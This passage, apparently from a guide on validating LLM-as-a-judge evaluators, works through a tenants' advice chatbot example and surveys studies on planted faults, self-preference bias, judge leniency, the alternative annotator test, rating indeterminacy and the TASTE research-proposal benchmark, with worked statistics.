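The two rankings agreed well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.96 for questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian topics, and from 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. For news summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model that wrote the damaged text and its prompt. (Translation from Czech to Ukrainian looked excellent, but partly because one measure discards Cyrillic letters and was therefore easy to rank last.)

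Someone with a new task can't assume that synthetic damage will reliably replace human judgment, because they can't tell in advance whether the correlation will be 0.9 or 0.04. Eigler and colleagues consider it a reliable substitute, especially for answering questions, but they acknowledge that new tasks may need a small set of human ratings. They also warn against using one model both to write the damaged texts and to judge them. A judge whose scores don't fall as the damage increases clearly has a problem, but the test is a poor way to choose between two judges that both pass.

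### A wrong deadline in 40 good answers

The tenants' service can plant a fault that matters to its users, such as a wrong deadline. It takes 40 good answers, each stating a deadline, from the batch that the caseworkers graded while revising the criterion. A short program doubles the time allowed, so "14 days" becomes "28 days", and moves any calendar date to match. It must change every mention of the deadline, because a contradiction would be easier to catch than a wrong deadline. Someone then reads the 40 edited answers to confirm that each deadline is now wrong.

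The service also makes two other versions of each answer. One removes the deadline, and the other expresses the same deadline differently, for example as "two weeks". The judge has the reference sheet in its prompt and answers only the question about deadlines. Suppose it gives these invented results:

| Version of the 40 answers | Correct verdict | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---:|---:|
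| Original | Pass | 38 | 2 |
| Same deadline, reworded | Pass | 37 | 3 |
| Deadline removed | Fail | 6 | 34 |
| Deadline doubled | Fail | 14 | 26 |

The judge still passes 14 of the 40 answers with a doubled deadline, or 35%. It fails 26, but it also failed two of the originals, so the effect of the fault is:

26/40 − 2/40 = 65% − 5% = 60 percentage points

For a missing deadline, the effect is 34/40 − 2/40 = 80 percentage points. The judge detects missing deadlines better than wrong ones. Rewording a correct deadline makes little difference, so editing alone does not explain these effects.

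To find out why the judge misses wrong deadlines, the service could run the doubled versions again without the reference sheet. If the judge still passes about 14, it probably isn't using the sheet. The service could then tell it to quote the relevant line before giving a verdict, and repeat the test on different answers.

With only 40 answers, the long-run share of doubled deadlines that the judge would pass could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%. That share also doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's real mistakes the judge would miss, because the chatbot may rarely double a deadline but often write "soon" or start counting from the wrong day. The service can add those errors to the test as caseworkers find them.

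### Identical and empty answers

When a judge compares two identical answers, it should declare a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness. They tested two Qwen models on 102 answers from RewardBench 2, using both a neutral prompt and a stricter one. Neither model picked a winner in any duplicate pair.

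No errors in 102 trials doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. The highest rate p that would still give no errors at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)¹⁰² = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.9%

A judge can also pass this check by declaring too many ties. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B called a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons between a good and a bad answer, and its success rate was 59%, down from 82% with the neutral prompt. Qwen3.6-35B's rate fell less, from 87% to 79%. Usami and colleagues therefore pair the duplicates with comparisons that have a clear winner. A user without labels can create such comparisons by planting faults in answers.

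Empty answers need a separate test. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of answers that were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 67% (80/120), but the actual rates were 0% for ordinary answers and 100% for empty ones. A service can avoid the problem by rejecting empty answers before they reach the judge.

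These tests also show whether the software can read the judge's verdicts. The model Devstral Small 2 put extra formatting around 211 of its 612 replies, which broke the required format, so the researchers reported no accuracy for it. If the software silently drops such replies, the remaining verdicts may not be representative.

The tenants' service can test a judge that scores one answer at a time by giving it a blank answer, or a good answer to a different tenant's question. Both should get failing scores. Passing this check shows only that the judge can handle the easiest cases.

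### How accurately judges apply single rubric items

The tenants' judge must answer three narrow yes-or-no questions, and judges still get many such questions wrong. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether a response meets one requirement of an instruction. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%.

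| Judge | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |

These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary cases. Pan, Lin and colleagues discarded every item on which four models initially agreed, so even the "easy" cases had caused some disagreement. The labels also came from models. For the hard cases, each label was the verdict on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed, which gives o3 an advantage in the table. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160.

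The study also found that GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it considered one requirement per request than when it handled the whole checklist in one request. Its accuracy was 82.2% versus 70.4% when it explained its reasoning first, and 75.5% versus 63.4% when it didn't. Separate requests cost more, but the tenants' service has only three questions and can easily afford them.

### Criteria a program can check, and the judge's own answers

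For some criteria, a program can produce the labels. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used such criteria to test whether judges are too lenient towards their own outputs. The criteria were formatting rules, such as "no commas", from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and software tests from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

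For each judge, they took the items that an output had failed and counted how many the judge wrongly passed. They then calculated:

self-preference ratio = wrong-pass rate on its own outputs / average wrong-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for two Gemma models. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so high accuracy doesn't rule out self-preference. On the formatting rules, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

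A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programming answers by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and 0 in the easiest, so difficulty explains only part of its result. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio in the hardest group was close to 1. A model that misunderstands a problem when answering it may also misunderstand it as a judge, which would produce a high ratio without any preference for its own writing.

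Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five other judges did, after correction for its general leniency. A vote among several judges reduced self-preference on the formatting rules but did not eliminate it.

Whatever the cause, the tenants' service would benefit from using a judge from a different model family than its chatbot. It can also write a program that compares the number of days in an answer with the reference sheet, and use it to check the judge's verdicts on the simplest cases. The program can't tell whether an answer names the right next step, so good results on deadlines are little evidence that the judge assesses next steps correctly.

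### Simulating judges to choose a measure

Before using a statistic to compare judges, a user can test whether it distinguishes good judges from bad ones. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated scores, based on the team's work translating old computer code into a modern language. The simulation had 100 items with true scores from 0 to 30, and 41 systems, each half a point better on average than the one before. Ten simulated judges scored the systems, and all were nearly accurate on 20 easy items. The other 80 items formed ten groups of eight, and the judges ranged from one that was biased and noisy on a single group to one that was biased and noisy on all ten.

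The researchers tried three measures that need no human labels. A t-test checks whether the judge gives the better system a significantly higher average score. Kendall's tau measures how similarly the judge ranks the items for the two systems, with 1 meaning the same order. An ordering test counts how often the judge scores the better system at least as high as the other system on the same item.

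| Measure | Best judge, systems 0.5 points apart | Worst judge, 0.5 points apart | Best judge, 5 points apart | Worst judge, 5 points apart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| t-test p-value | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordering test | 64.8% | 57.2% | 94.4% | 79.9% |

The t-test is a poor measure of a judge because even the worst judge passes once the systems are a few points apart. The ordering test distinguishes better judges from worse ones, but only if the user knows how far apart the systems are. A result of about 80% could come from the third-best judge on systems 2 points apart or from the worst judge on systems 5 points apart. Kendall's tau depends much less on that gap, and Amram and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a rough threshold for a good judge.

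That threshold would be risky to use elsewhere because the simulated judges mainly made random errors. A judge that ignored the answers and scored only the questions would rank the items identically for both systems and get a perfect tau of 1. The simulation is informative only if its judges make the same kinds of errors as real judges.

The tenants' service can use the same idea to choose a measure for its later comparison with the caseworkers. Imagine two judges grading 150 good and 50 bad answers. One passes 94% of the good answers and catches 40% of the bad ones, like the judge in the original example. The other passes 82% of the good answers and catches 76% of the bad ones. They get the same number right:

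First judge: 141 + 20 = 161

Second judge: 123 + 38 = 161

Both evaluators are 80.5% accurate, but the second catches nearly twice as many bad answers. Their kappa values differ (0.40 and 0.53), and the true negative rate shows the difference most directly. The service can therefore rule out accuracy as its main measure before anyone labels an answer.

### Agreement with the people who wrote the criterion

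A judge can be stable, respond to the criterion and catch planted faults, and still disagree with the people who defined the criterion. *MAWILE* (2026) is a tool that runs many such checks by editing prompts, rubrics, inputs and outputs. The same caveat applies to it, because a judge whose verdicts stay the same after every irrelevant edit may still be applying the wrong rubric. Choi and colleagues found that when models rated image quality with a fixed prompt, their scores had high marginal reliability, from 0.80 to 0.96, but almost no correlation with people's scores. A calibration proof covered later shows that unlabelled data also can't guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a good answer.

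The tenants' judge might accept "within 14 days" whenever the number is right, while the caseworkers require the answer to also say when the 14 days begin. The judge would still give the same verdict on repeated runs and after harmless rewording, and it would fail the answer if the number changed to 28. The service would discover the disagreement only by comparing the judge's verdicts with the caseworkers' labels.

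## Comparing the judge with people on the target task

Once the tenants' service has finished the unlabelled checks and frozen its criterion and prompt, its caseworkers can label the fresh set of 200 answers and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The usefulness of the comparison depends on who labels the answers, which answers they label, and how the service summarises the result.

### Who should label

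The labels should come from the people who wrote the criterion, or from others who know the subject and have practised applying the criterion. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three people, and experts where possible. With two, a tester can see which one the judge agrees with more, but has no consensus to compare the judge with. Three people provide a majority label and show how often a competent person departs from it. Each should work alone and without seeing the judge's verdicts, which might influence their own.

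Sometimes only one expert is available, such as a housing lawyer. Calderon and colleagues suggest treating the expert's labels as correct and testing whether the judge matches those labels better than less expert staff do. The comparison is fair if those staff would otherwise do the grading.

The labelling is manageable. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that people spent 200 hours labelling items for a study of feedback on student programs. That comes to about 5,000 items, at a little over two minutes each. At that pace, three caseworkers could each label all 200 answers in about 24 hours of combined work.

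### Finding enough bad answers

A random sample of the chatbot's recent answers is the safest choice, because it resembles what the judge will grade. The trouble is that a decent chatbot produces few bad answers, and the true negative rate depends only on those. In the running example, the judge catches 20 of 50 bad answers, a rate of 40%. A standard 95% interval for a share p out of n cases (the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96) is:

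(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%. In the long run, the judge might catch anywhere from little more than a quarter to more than half of the chatbot's bad answers. The true positive rate of 94% comes from 150 good answers, and its interval is much narrower, from 89% to 97%.

The table shows how the interval shrinks if the judge keeps catching 40% of bad answers, and how many answers the caseworkers would have to label.

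| Bad answers in sample | Caught | 95% interval | Labels needed if 25% are bad | Labels needed if 7.5% are bad |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 6 | 20% to 64% | 60 | 200 |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | 200 | 667 |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | 400 | 1,333 |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% | 800 | 2,667 |

Labeling 200 randomly chosen answers is therefore tolerable for measuring the judge's true negative rate if the chatbot is wrong 25% of the time, but nearly useless if it is wrong 7.5% of the time.

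The service can find bad answers faster by sampling more heavily where it expects them, but then it has to weight the results. Suppose it has 2,000 recent answers, of which the judge passed 1,710 and failed 290. The caseworkers label 100 from each group and find 18 bad answers among the passes and 69 among the fails. Counted directly, the judge caught 69 of 87 bad answers, or 79%. That figure is badly wrong, because each labelled pass stands for 17.1 answers and each labelled fail for only 2.9:

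Bad answers caught: 69 × 2.9 ≈ 200

Bad answers missed: 18 × 17.1 ≈ 308

True negative rate: 200 / 508 ≈ 39%

The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the plain count from 200 random answers, because it also uses the judge's verdicts on the 1,800 unlabelled answers. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 18 missed answers, so any extra labels should go to answers the judge passed.

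Other signals, such as a tenant asking the same question again, can guide the sampling, and they need the same weighting. Answers from an older, worse chatbot are a riskier source because its mistakes may be easier to spot than the current one's.

### Why overall agreement hides a lenient judge

Jain and colleagues measured how misleading a judge's accuracy can be. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 5,520 valid items and 453 invalid ones, which made incorrect suggestions or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

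Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be 90.7% accurate, and one that approved everything would be 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of the 14 judges, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of the 14. Its accuracy works out at about 81.5%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pass over the judge that caught the most invalid feedback.

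Cohen's kappa doesn't help much in choosing between the judges here. It is about 0.24 for the lenient judge and 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini, the stricter of the two, catches twice as many errors. Nearly four in five of Gemini's objections would be to valid feedback. Which judge is better depends on whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm, so the choice can't be made from a single agreement figure. The measures to report are therefore the true positive rate and the true negative rate, each with its interval.

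Adding more judges did little to fix the leniency. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected an item whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9%, and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. But finding the right threshold requires labelled data.

Missing verdicts caused further errors. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable, often because the output didn't match the required format. When Jain and colleagues used the majority vote to estimate the share of valid feedback from each model, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points, and repairing the data cut it to 4.8 points. A service should count unusable verdicts separately and decide in advance how to handle the affected answers.

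This was one demanding task, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may well catch more mistakes. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was also too lenient when Zhu had it check science answers, so leniency is the first thing to look for in a new judge.

### Choosing which answers to label

Some judges give graded scores, and their users usually want to know how closely those scores correlate with people's. For this case, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, offer a way to get more from a small labelling budget. Other language models first score every answer in the pool, which is cheap, and the tester calculates the judge's average correlation with them. The program then draws 20 random subsets of the size people can afford to label, and calculates the same average in each. People label the subset S that minimises:

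|r(S) − r(all answers)|

where r is the judge's average correlation with the other models. If r is 0.70 for the whole pool, for example, a subset with 0.71 is a better choice than one with 0.55. The method assumes that a subset which misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models will also misrepresent its agreement with people.

Unell and colleagues tested the method with five judges, 15 sets of human ratings and between 5 and 50 labels. On average, the error in the estimated correlation was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and reaching the same error took 32.5% fewer labels. In a medical example, 25 labels were enough instead of 50, which saves $1,041.67 at five minutes a label and $500 an hour.

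The gains are averages, so a user who runs the procedure once may not see them. Metric Match beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. With 50 labels, it had little advantage left, beating random selection in 46.5% to 52.8% of trials, depending on the measure of agreement.

It also doesn't suit the tenants' service very well. Unell and colleagues built it for correlations and didn't test it on true negative rates. If all the models tend to approve bad answers, their agreement with one another doesn't help identify those answers. The service would save about two hours of a caseworker's time but lose the simple random sample that the usual intervals assume.

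### The alternative annotator test

The service needs to know how well a caseworker would do before deciding that a true negative rate of 40% is too low. If a single caseworker missed half of the answers that colleagues consider bad, the judge, which misses 60%, would not be much worse. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to make this comparison. It checks whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does.

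The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as that person, and the share who gave the same label as the judge.
2. Give the judge a win on the item if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a win if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. A tie is a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items that each of them wins, and test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin ε.
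4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, which is the share of people for whom the judge passes step 3 after the correction. The judge passes the whole test if ω is at least 0.5.

For step 3, let d be 1 on items that only the person wins, −1 on items that only the judge wins, and 0 on ties. The test statistic is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

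where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of items. A strongly negative t means that the judge trails the person by less than ε, if it trails at all.

The correction in step 4 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three people, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the middle one with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as a win, as do all smaller ones. The judge needs two wins out of the three to pass.

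The margin ε accounts for a judge being cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. They add that the choice should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. This matters for the tenants' service because the suggested margin is largest for experts, who are often hired because mistakes are serious.

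With ε at 0.2, 50 to 100 items were usually enough for a good judge to pass. With ε at 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150. These sample sizes are large enough for this test but too small to estimate the true negative rate precisely, since only about 25 of 100 answers from the chatbot would be bad.

### Which judges passed

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with up to six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B. The table gives the results when the models received instructions but no examples.

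| Dataset and task | People | ε | Models that passed | Best winning rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WAX: relation between two words | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | 0.50 |
| LGBTeen: support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 | 0.75 |
| MT-Bench: better of two conversations | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |
| Framing: themes in climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 1.00 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.90 |
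| SummEval: quality of summaries | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.92 |
| CEBaB-S: stars for restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of shapes | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.66 |

(The paper's text lists Lesion among the datasets on which almost all models passed, but its results give two of four.)

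Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped most models, and two then passed on SummEval. The failure on MT-Bench is surprising because Zheng and colleagues had found GPT-4 about as good as human experts there. But it may be weak evidence about the models, because the alt-test used only 120 MT-Bench items with about two labels each, so "the remaining people" usually meant one person.

Results also varied between criteria in the same dataset. On the skin lesions, every model passed on features that depend on colour, such as a bluish glow, but most failed on asymmetry and border. The tenants' service should therefore test its judge on each of its three questions separately.

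Researchers already use the test to defend their choice of judge. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) cites it to justify using Gemini 3 Flash to score answers to questions that contain false assumptions. How informative a pass is depends on the mix of labels.

### How a judge can pass and still miss most bad answers

Suppose three caseworkers labelled the service's 200 answers, and their majority votes produced the 150 good and 50 bad labels in the running example. The table below, which uses invented numbers, compares the judge's verdicts with the individual votes.

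| Caseworkers' votes | Answers | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three pass | 126 | 117 | 9 |
| Two pass, one fails | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| One passes, two fail | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| All three fail | 29 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 171 | 29 |

This is the same judge as before, which passes 30 of the 50 bad answers. If the three caseworkers dissent equally often, each agrees with their colleagues on 85% of labels, on average, and the judge agrees with the caseworkers on 80%.

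Now leave out one caseworker. She beats the judge on 18 answers, those on which all three caseworkers agree and the judge doesn't. The judge beats her on 8 answers, which she alone failed. The other 174 are ties. She therefore wins 192 of 200 answers (96%) and the judge wins 182 (91%), so d̄ is 0.05, the same as the gap between 85% and 80%. The service treats its caseworkers as skilled annotators and sets ε at 0.15:

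t = (0.05 − 0.15) / (0.358 / √200) ≈ −3.95

The p-value is below 0.001 for all three caseworkers. The winning rate is 1, and the judge passes easily even though it misses 60% of the bad answers.

A judge that passes every answer does surprisingly well too. Each caseworker beats it on the 29 answers that all three failed, and it beats each caseworker on the same 8 as before, so d̄ is 21/200, or 0.105. If the service counts its caseworkers as experts and sets ε at 0.2:

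t = (0.105 − 0.2) / (0.418 / √200) ≈ −3.21

The p-value is about 0.001 for each of the three caseworkers, so this judge also passes even though it reads nothing. With ε at 0.15, the p-value would be about 0.07 and the judge would fail. But if only 7.5% of the answers were bad, it would pass with ε at 0.15 even if the caseworkers agreed on every label.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which occurred in their own data. On SummEval's consistency ratings, the experts gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave it 97% of the time and beat all three experts, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but it beat none of the experts.

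Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that the 50 bad answers count as much in total as the 150 good ones. If the caseworkers agreed on every label, the judge that passes everything would trail them by 50 percentage points. The running example's judge would trail by the average of its two error rates, (6% + 60%) / 2 = 33 points. Both would fail at any of the suggested margins. A service with few bad outputs should use the weighted version and publish the true negative rate next to it.

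The leave-one-out idea also gives a simple comparison that needs no margin. The table implies that a caseworker's two colleagues both fail 36 answers, on average. The caseworker fails 29 of these (81%) and the judge fails 20 (56%). When both colleagues pass an answer, the caseworker also passes it 94% of the time and the judge 93%. This judge could stand in for a caseworker in recognising good answers, but not in catching bad ones.

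*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related breakdown for judges in software engineering, which groups items by how much people agreed about them and compares the judge with a held-out person within each group. For the tenants' service, the judge caught 20 of the 29 answers that all three caseworkers failed but none of the 21 that only two of them failed, a difference that the overall rate doesn't show.

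### When more than one label is acceptable

Those 21 answers may be hard cases that the judge got wrong, or "pass" and "fail" may both be reasonable labels for them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the second possibility, which they call rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that forcing each rater to choose a single label can lead a tester to select the wrong judge.

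The problem arises because people and judges may settle such cases differently. Suppose an answer says the tenant "should reply within 14 days of the notice", and the notice has two dates. A caseworker and a judge might both rate either label as defensible. If the caseworker tends to choose "fail" when in doubt and the judge tends to choose "pass", they will seem to disagree even though they assess the answer the same way.

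Alternatively, raters can give a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable. In this invented example, many caseworkers grade one answer, and two judges each grade it many times. The service wants to pass any answer that at least half of its caseworkers would accept.

| | Choose "pass" when forced | Include "pass" in response set | Result at 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Caseworkers | 40% | 58% | Pass |
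| Judge A | 40% | 40% | Fail |
| Judge B | 55% | 58% | Pass |

The caseworkers' 58% consists of the 40% who chose "pass" and the 18% who chose "fail" but would have accepted either label (30% of the 60% who chose "fail"). Judge B makes the right decision, although only judge A perfectly matches the caseworkers' forced choices.

To compare response sets, Guerdan and colleagues calculate, for each item, how often people include each label and how often the judge does. They then average the squared differences:

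error = average over items of Σₖ (judge's rate for label k − people's rate for label k)²

They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected using standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse in use than those selected using response sets, though on some tasks both approaches picked the same judge.

An earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), used eight models. When rating the fluency of summaries, the models differed widely in how they handled doubtful cases. The chance that a model that had chosen the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. On the same task, one common forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing a judge by that measure would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent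 summaries.

The datasets in these experiments contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume which other labels people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the spread of people's labels with the spread of the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets until the researchers assumed that 20% to 30% of people who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one. Nobody knows whether caseworkers reach that level, but the service can ask them which labels they would accept.

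The easiest remedy is to remove the ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to resolve doubtful cases, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. The caseworkers have already removed some ambiguity by requiring an answer to state the event from which a period runs. Where doubt remains, they can give response sets for only some of the items. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the rest of the forced-choice data almost fully.

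The tenants' service could start with the 45 answers on which its caseworkers disagreed. If they decide that both labels are reasonable for all 21 answers that two of them failed, the judge's passes on those answers no longer count as mistakes, and its true negative rate is 20 out of 29, or 69%. If they decide that those answers are bad, the rate stays at 40%.

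## Tasks on which experts themselves disagree

The caseworkers' three questions have answers that someone can look up. The tenants' service might also want to know whether the chatbot recommends the wisest course, such as challenging an eviction notice or negotiating for more time. No reference sheet has that answer, and two experienced housing lawyers could read the same letter and disagree. It is hard to test an LLM judge on such a criterion because the experts' labels are uncertain. The best-documented attempts to handle this come from the evaluation of research proposals, where nobody knows in advance which projects will be worthwhile.

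### How TASTE turns opinions into labels

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

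To see which opinions were worth using as labels, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table shows how often they agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
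| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement was close to chance both before and after it. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after talking, where it was 68%. That figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that the conversation added something, though the difference could also be due to chance.

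For the benchmark, the researchers kept pairs of proposals that one person had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy by taking one score for each proposal from someone outside the labeller's discussion and checking whether the proposal the labeller preferred scored higher. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs that didn't tie. This figure depends on which pairs the ten-pair limit removes, and other choices gave 70% to 82%. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83%.

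Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, the most of the 19 models. Kimi K3 matched 59%, GPT-5.6-sol matched 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 41%, the fewest. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

### What 92 pairs can show

A judge that guesses on 92 pairs will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

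√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

So about 95% of guessing judges would score between 40% and 60%, and Fable 5 is right at the edge of that range. It is also the best of 19. The highest of 19 independent scores is on average about 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, so if every model had been guessing, the winner would be expected to score

50 + 1.84 × 5.2 ≈ 60%

The 19 scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. (The models probably share some errors, which would make the expected top score a little lower.) The benchmark therefore gives almost no basis for ranking the models. The same goes for Wang's result, because a score would have to fall to about 39% to be clearly worse than guessing.

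The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is on firmer ground. If the pairs were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 85) ≈ 7 percentage points

With a margin of error of 13 points, the 17-point gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. But the pairs aren't independent, since four proposals appear in ten pairs each. If the 92 pairs carried only as much information as 46 independent ones, the margin of error would grow to 19 points, and the gap might be zero. On the 52 pairs that don't involve those four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, but the sample is far too small to confirm a difference of that size. I think most of these models do much worse than the researchers, who scored 77% against a model average of 52%. The best model probably does worse too, though nobody can yet say by how much.

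A perfect judge wouldn't score 100% either. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77, so q ≈ 0.87

A judge that always picked the better proposal would match about 87% of the labels. This calculation assumes that one proposal in every pair is better, which may be false, as in Guerdan and colleagues' work on rating indeterminacy.

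### Clear cases and a few people's taste

Because of the filters, the 77% describes unusually clear cases. Among the post-discussion comparisons between proposals for the same question, fewer than a fifth were made with strong confidence, and only about 5% also had a two-point gap. A research funder who used a judge to sort every incoming proposal would mostly face the kind of pair on which these researchers agreed about half the time, and there may be no shared preference for the judge to match. The human figure may also be slightly too high, because Baig and colleagues checked whether their filters worked on the same data they used to estimate that figure.

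The labels also reflect only a few people's taste. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 and another supplied 27. A model with good judgment could still score badly by disagreeing with those two.

Yet a comparison without such filters can mislead. In a side experiment, researchers compared proposals written by people with proposals from the model, without stating their confidence or discussing their choices. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in quality. The even split is therefore little evidence that the model writes proposals as well as people do.

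### Ten minutes per proposal

One objection to the comparison is that neither the researchers nor the models could evaluate the proposals thoroughly. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens and couldn't search the literature. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but most of the other models didn't clearly improve.

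More time would probably resolve some of the human disagreements too. Fable 5 sorted 129 of them by cause, using transcripts of the discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another hour of reading wouldn't necessarily settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique would perform, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and tractability (how feasible a project is) should count.

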